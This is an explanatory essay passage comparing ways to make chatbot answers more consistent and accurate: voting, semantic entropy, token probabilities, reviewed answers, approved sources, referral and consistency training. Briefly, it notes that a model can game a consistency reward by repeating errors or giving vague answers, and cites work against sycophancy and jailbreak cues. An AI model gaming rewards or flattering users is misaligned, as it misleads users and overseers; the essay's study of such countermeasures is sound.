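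Peter and colleagues warn against seeking diversity for its own sake, because training also removes toxic and irrelevant answers, and their method doesn't show which policies work. It does show that training may leave little variety for a lower temperature to remove. In the poverty test, training cut the odds that a reply would mention landlord reform by a factor of about 22. If 200,000 of a million users would see it mentioned by the raw model, about 11,000 would after training. If we treat the mention as a single yes-or-no draw, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce those 11,000 to about 130.

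## Other ways to make answers steadier

Lowering the temperature makes answers steadier by changing how the software picks each token. A company can also compare several finished answers, change what the model reads, or train it differently. Several of these methods work on services that no longer accept a temperature setting, but only some make answers more accurate.

### Taking a vote

The simplest alternative is to draw several answers to the same question and return the commonest one. If the right answer to a yes-or-no question has a 70% chance on each draw, it wins a vote of five 84% of the time. This is the chance of getting three, four or five right answers:

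10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If the right answer has a 40% chance against one wrong alternative, it wins only 32% of five-answer votes. Halving the temperature gave almost the same results for these two questions (84% and 31%), so a vote of five has about the same effect but takes five times as much computing. A vote of fifteen widens the gap to 95% and 21%.

The mathematics comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about juries choosing between two verdicts. If jurors vote independently, enlarging the jury makes the majority more likely to be right when each juror is right more than half the time, and more likely to be wrong when each is right less than half the time. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a paper on when to overrule the majority, points out that the guarantee also fails when the voters' errors are linked.

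Voting has one advantage over a low temperature because it compares whole answers rather than single tokens. In the earlier example, where denials split between "No" and "There", greedy decoding always affirmed the false claim. A vote of five answers would deny it 68% of the time, and a larger vote would deny it more often.

On hard questions, taking a vote among several sampled answers can hurt more often than it helps. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) asked two small models 198 graduate-level science questions, at least 64 times each. Compared with a single draw, a vote of 64 made the right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because the chance of a right answer rose a lot on a few questions. Both models scored not far above the 25% expected from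 guessing, and the losses include questions where an already small chance of a right answer fell to zero. Voting should work better for a chatbot that usually answers correctly. On mathematics problems that models mostly got right, Althoubi found that a vote of eight removed about a quarter of the errors.

Giving more weight to the answers that look most confident doesn't seem to help. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that weighting answers by their probability often does worse than counting them equally.

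Polling different models would help more if they made different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. That comparison slightly favours the single model, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers have been marked. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap on open questions. When one Qwen model gave the same wrong answer in every sample, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the overlap, since they give every model the same few wrong options.

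A service can also reword the question several times, answer each version and return the most common answer. This should give more similar answers to users who phrase the same question differently. Lowering the temperature hardly did so in the SaGE study of moral questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on carefully checked rewordings, with random sampling turned off. For some models, up to 47% of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting results.

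Voting across the rewordings barely changed accuracy. GPT-4.1 went from 38.3% to 38.4% on short factual questions and from 76.3% to 75.1% on questions about common misconceptions. Faghih and colleagues do report some improvement from a related method in which the model itself rewords the question.

### Disagreement as a warning

A company can put the same draws to a different use. If the answers scatter, the model may be guessing, and the service can warn the user, search for more evidence or decline to answer. The best-known way to measure this scatter is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on six open-weight models and GPT-4. It works like this:

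1. The service draws ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. A language model sorts them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the French capital.
3. The service works out what share of the answers falls in each group and calculates the entropy of those shares.
4. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the service treats the answer as unreliable.

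The entropy in the third step is the logarithm of the "effective number" that measured variety in the example about Ukrainian territory, with groups of answers in place of positions:

SE = −sum_c P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the share of the draws that fall in group c. (The main version of the method also uses token probabilities, but the simple shares work about as well and suit services that hide the probabilities.)

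Suppose a chatbot answers the question about Ukrainian biological weapons ten times:

| Ten replies | Semantic entropy | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten denials, all worded differently | 0 | The user gets a true answer |
| Seven denials, three affirmations | 0.61 | The service warns or searches again |
| Five denials, five affirmations | 0.69 | The service warns or searches again |
| Ten affirmations | 0 | The user gets a false answer with no warning |

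Without the grouping, the ten differently worded denials would score 2.30, the highest possible value for ten draws, and the service would raise a false alarm.

The experiment measured scatter across ten answers drawn with normal randomness, but judged accuracy on a separate answer drawn at a temperature of 0.1. A company could do the same, giving users a steady reply while it checks the model's uncertainty in the background. The ten test answers would still need normal randomness, because at temperature zero they would show almost no scatter.

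Farquhar and colleagues measured how often semantic entropy gave a randomly chosen right answer a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy calculated without regard to meaning averaged 0.691.

Long replies need an extra step, because two accounts of a war may differ only in which facts they mention. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied. This makes the method usable for replies of several paragraphs, but every claim needs its own set of sampled answers.

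Sorting answers by meaning can also go wrong. In one example, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The software put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer. Casualty figures would cause similar trouble unless someone decided how close two estimates must be to count as the same.

### When agreement misleads

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy cannot catch errors a model has learned and repeats, the case in the last row of the table. Tan and colleagues tested it across four models and two sets of questions. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for errors that stayed the same in every sample, which is about as good as chance or worse.

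That collapse follows largely from the definition, since the second group contains only wrong answers on which all the samples agreed. Right answers sometimes vary a little, so they can look less certain than these errors. A better detector used the model's internal activity as it processed an answer, and adding the same data from a second model helped detect the repeated errors in every test. This requires access to both models' internals, which outside developers rarely have.

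*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also found that errors that persist when the question is reworded are the hardest to detect and to reduce. It calls these persistent errors "confabulations", whereas earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues uses that word for errors that change from one sampled answer to the next.

This blind spot matters more the more often a model repeats the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 draws per question. On the same kind of graduate-level science questions that Bahuguna used, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of draws for about three-quarters of the questions. That answer was wrong for 48% of these high-agreement questions.

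Keeping only the questions with high agreement raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 48% to 52%. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step, the same filter raised accuracy more, from 58% to 72%. These questions are exceptionally hard for models of that generation, so the figures aren't estimates of error rates on ordinary questions about elections or medicines. They do show that a service can't promise accuracy just because its sampled answers agree.

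*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) raises a more basic objection to treating the share of matching answers as a model's degree of confidence, as researchers often do. The share depends partly on sampling settings that the researcher chose, whereas any confidence a model has in a claim ought to be a fact about the model. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 replies, researchers using this measure infer that it is about 95% sure. A lower temperature would raise that share without changing the model, and a very low top-p would make almost any answer look certain.

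Keeling and Street consider the reply that a temperature of 1 with no cut-offs is less arbitrary than other settings because it draws tokens in the proportions the model learned in training. They accept that this deals with the distortion, but they still see no explanation of why the resulting shares should track confidence.

This objection matters less to a company that only wants to flag unreliable answers, because semantic entropy is useful for that if it separates right answers from wrong ones in tests. It matters more when the service turns the share into a statement such as "95% certain", which users will take to mean that the answer is 95% likely to be true. The objection also matters in practice because a warning threshold chosen at one temperature can stop working if the provider changes the default.

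### Reading the probabilities directly

Researchers can read the probabilities a model has already computed instead of estimating them by drawing ten or fifty answers. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, read the probabilities at the first token that settles the choice, then divide each option's probability by the total for all the options at that token.

In the original biological-weapons example, the first token was "No" with a probability of 0.60, "There" with 0.30 and "Yes" with 0.10. If a run begins with "No" or "Yes", the first token decides the answer, and denial's share is 0.60 / 0.70, or 0.86. If it begins with "There", the answer is decided a few tokens later, and denial's share is about 1. Over many runs, the average share is 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.90, which is also how often the chatbot denies the story. Sun and Zhang prove that the average share always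 matches the denial rate when sampling is at a temperature of 1 without cut-offs. This match is not guaranteed at other temperatures.

Reading the probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In their test, GPT-4o chose between two brands of nappies, or neither, at 16 different prices. To estimate the effect of price on the choice to within 10%, they needed 5 runs per price when they read the probabilities and 93 when they counted the choices. To estimate it to within 5%, they needed 16 and 383 respectively. Because the choice had no right answer, the test shows that the method measures a model's tendencies in fewer runs, but it doesn't show that the method detects falsehoods.

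The method is also much less useful when a model reasons before it answers. Bahuguna's models wrote out several hundred tokens of working and then a letter for the chosen option. In one of them, even when an answer differed from the model's usual answer to the same question, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times as probable as the next most probable letter. The working had already settled the answer, so the final token's probability didn't indicate how easily the working could have led to a different one. In one model, Althoubi found that a high answer probability predicted correct answers with reasoning off and wrong answers with it on.

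Keeling and Street add that a chatbot's probabilities are for tokens rather than for the claims it might be confident in. A chatbot can affirm a claim with "Yes", "Sure" or "Absolutely", and it is unclear how to count "Probably". The probabilities also change when the question is reworded.

Several leading services no longer return token probabilities, and Bahuguna's provider gave them for only the five most probable tokens at each step. Detailed probabilities make it easier to train an imitation of a model, so companies have a commercial motive to hide them, but it is uncertain whether this explains the recent restrictions. Sun and Zhang ask for disclosure that balances confidentiality against the needs of people who use the output.

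### Reviewed answers, approved sources and referral

Votes, warnings and probabilities all rely on what the model has already learned. If it has learned something false, the company has to supply better information from outside the model.

The strictest way is to store an answer that an expert has checked and show it to everyone who asks the question. This keeps both the wording and the substance steady. Each reply costs almost nothing, and most of the money goes on writing and updating the answers, which cover only questions that someone foresaw. Suppose a chatbot gives false answers to 5% of sensitive questions, and reviewed answers with an error rate of 0.5% cover 60% of them. The overall error rate falls to 2.3%, and almost nine-tenths of the remaining errors come from questions without a reviewed answer. Software must also match each question to the right answer. For example, a stored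 statement that the Bucha massacre was real is not enough for someone who asks how investigators established what happened there.

A looser method lets the model write the answer, but only from documents approved in advance. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, recommends this so that the system can show where a claim came from and refuse to answer when the documents don't cover the question.

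Giving a chatbot the same sources each time also makes its answers steadier. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) tested a small Llama model on five rewordings of each question, using Wikipedia passages and no random sampling. The passages found for two rewordings overlapped by only 27% to 52%. When every rewording came with the same passages, agreement between the answers rose by 9 to 22 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. Average accuracy barely changed because the passages were no better than before. Approved sources improve accuracy only when they are more reliable than what the search would have found.

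Freeman and colleagues compared five ways of improving prompts for industrial tasks. The most successful was to supply a structured register of facts about the equipment. The model that wrote the answers also judged them, and it rated this method above the ordinary prompt in all 100 trials. The researchers warn that these ratings don't establish truth. Their practical test, whether an expert could trace each key claim back to the material supplied, is still a good one for sensitive subjects.

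Referral goes furthest, because the chatbot sends the user to an official body instead of answering. Google moved in this direction when it replaced election summaries with lists of links. Such lists score perfectly on a count of errors, even if the voter never finds the right polling date. Referral suits questions about voting rules and medicine doses, where one body is responsible for the answer, but it works badly for questions about a war, where the official bodies include the governments fighting it.

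### Training a model to ignore the wording

Companies can also train a model to give the same answer however a question is worded. Researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland developed a method for this, Con-RAG, for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. During training, the model wrote four answers to each of six rewordings of a question. Each answer was rewarded for resembling the answers to the other rewordings and, where the correct answer was known, for accuracy.

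These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, again without random sampling:

| Question set | Rewarded for accuracy too | Agreement across rewordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Yes | 77.8% → 91.3% | 56% → 77% |
| HotpotQA (short facts) | Yes | 62.5% → 73.6% | 37% → 45% |
| ELI5 (long explanations) | No | 62.8% → 72.7% | 74% → 78% |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | No | 53.2% → 59.3% | 61% → 59% |

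Agreement rose in every case. Accuracy on TriviaQA also rose sharply, but much of that gain came from writing answers in the expected form, since the measure required an exact match with the expected text. When the researchers counted any reply that contained the right answer, the gain was smaller, from 74% to 83%. Without a reward for accuracy, the results were mixed.

A separate test with a smaller model compared the effects of the two rewards. On TriviaQA, training for consistency alone gave 79.0% agreement and 51.5% accuracy, training for accuracy alone gave 75.0% agreement and 54.0% accuracy, and training for both gave 81.8% agreement and 60.0% accuracy. The two aims can therefore support each other, but a company that wants accurate answers has to train for accuracy directly.

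A model can earn the consistency reward by repeating the same error or by giving a vague answer, such as "It depends on whom you ask", however the question is worded. To discourage this, the researchers limited how far the model could drift from its original behaviour. Their reward also counted shared words, but contradictory answers can share most of their words, as "Ukraine developed biological weapons" and "Ukraine never developed biological weapons" do. On sensitive subjects, a reward that compares meanings would be safer, though it takes more computing.

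*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes rewarding a model for being helpful and for giving equally informative answers to equivalent questions. Equally informative answers can still contradict each other, so this approach addresses a different kind of unfairness, where one user gets a full reply and another gets a sparse one.

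Similar training may help when users push back. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains models to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains irrelevant cues, such as those that lead a model to flatter the user or abandon its safety rules. Temperature had no clear effect on whether models gave up correct answers under pressure, so training is a more promising remedy. The difficulty is deciding which cues are irrelevant, since a link to new evidence might justify changing an answer about Bucha, but a user saying "I'm sure you're wrong" should not change it.

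All of this training requires access to the model's weights, so only the company that made the model can do it, unless the model is open-weight. The training doesn't raise the cost of each reply, but the company has to repeat it, along with the tests, for each new model.

### Matching the method to the question

The methods work best in combination, and the ones that need the most computation only need to run on sensitive questions. If 5% of a service's questions are sensitive and it generates ten extra answers for each of those, it generates about 50% more answers in total. Generating ten extra answers for every question would produce eleven times as many answers as generating one per question.

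For a well-known false story, a company could start with a reviewed answer, fall back on approved sources, and flag questions for a human check when sampled answers vary. Where the facts are uncertain, variation is useful because differing casualty estimates, for example, can prompt the chatbot to look for a range and say whose figures they are. On a question of values, variation reflects the range of available positions rather than an error, so the chatbot can set out the main ones.

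| Method | Settled fact | Uncertain fact | Matter of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Helps if the model is usually right; makes learned errors more common | Tends to pick one figure and hide the range | Pushes everyone towards the commonest view |
| Warning when answers disagree | Catches errors that vary; misses those that repeat | Good fit, if it leads to a range or a new search | Reveals several views, but is no sign of error |
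| Reading probabilities | Cheap check on short answers; weak after long reasoning | Awkward for figures that span several tokens | Shows which way the model leans, not which view is right |
| Reviewed answers | Best fit for known false stories | Good fit, if dated and given as a range | Suitable only for a balanced summary |
| Approved sources | Good fit, if the sources are sound | Good fit, if they include rival estimates | Useful only if they cover the main positions |
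| Referral to an official body | Good fit for voting rules and medical advice | Depends on a trusted body publishing estimates | Poor fit |
| Consistency training | Useful when combined with a reward for accuracy | Useful if it rewards stating the range | Can give one view to everyone, however they ask |
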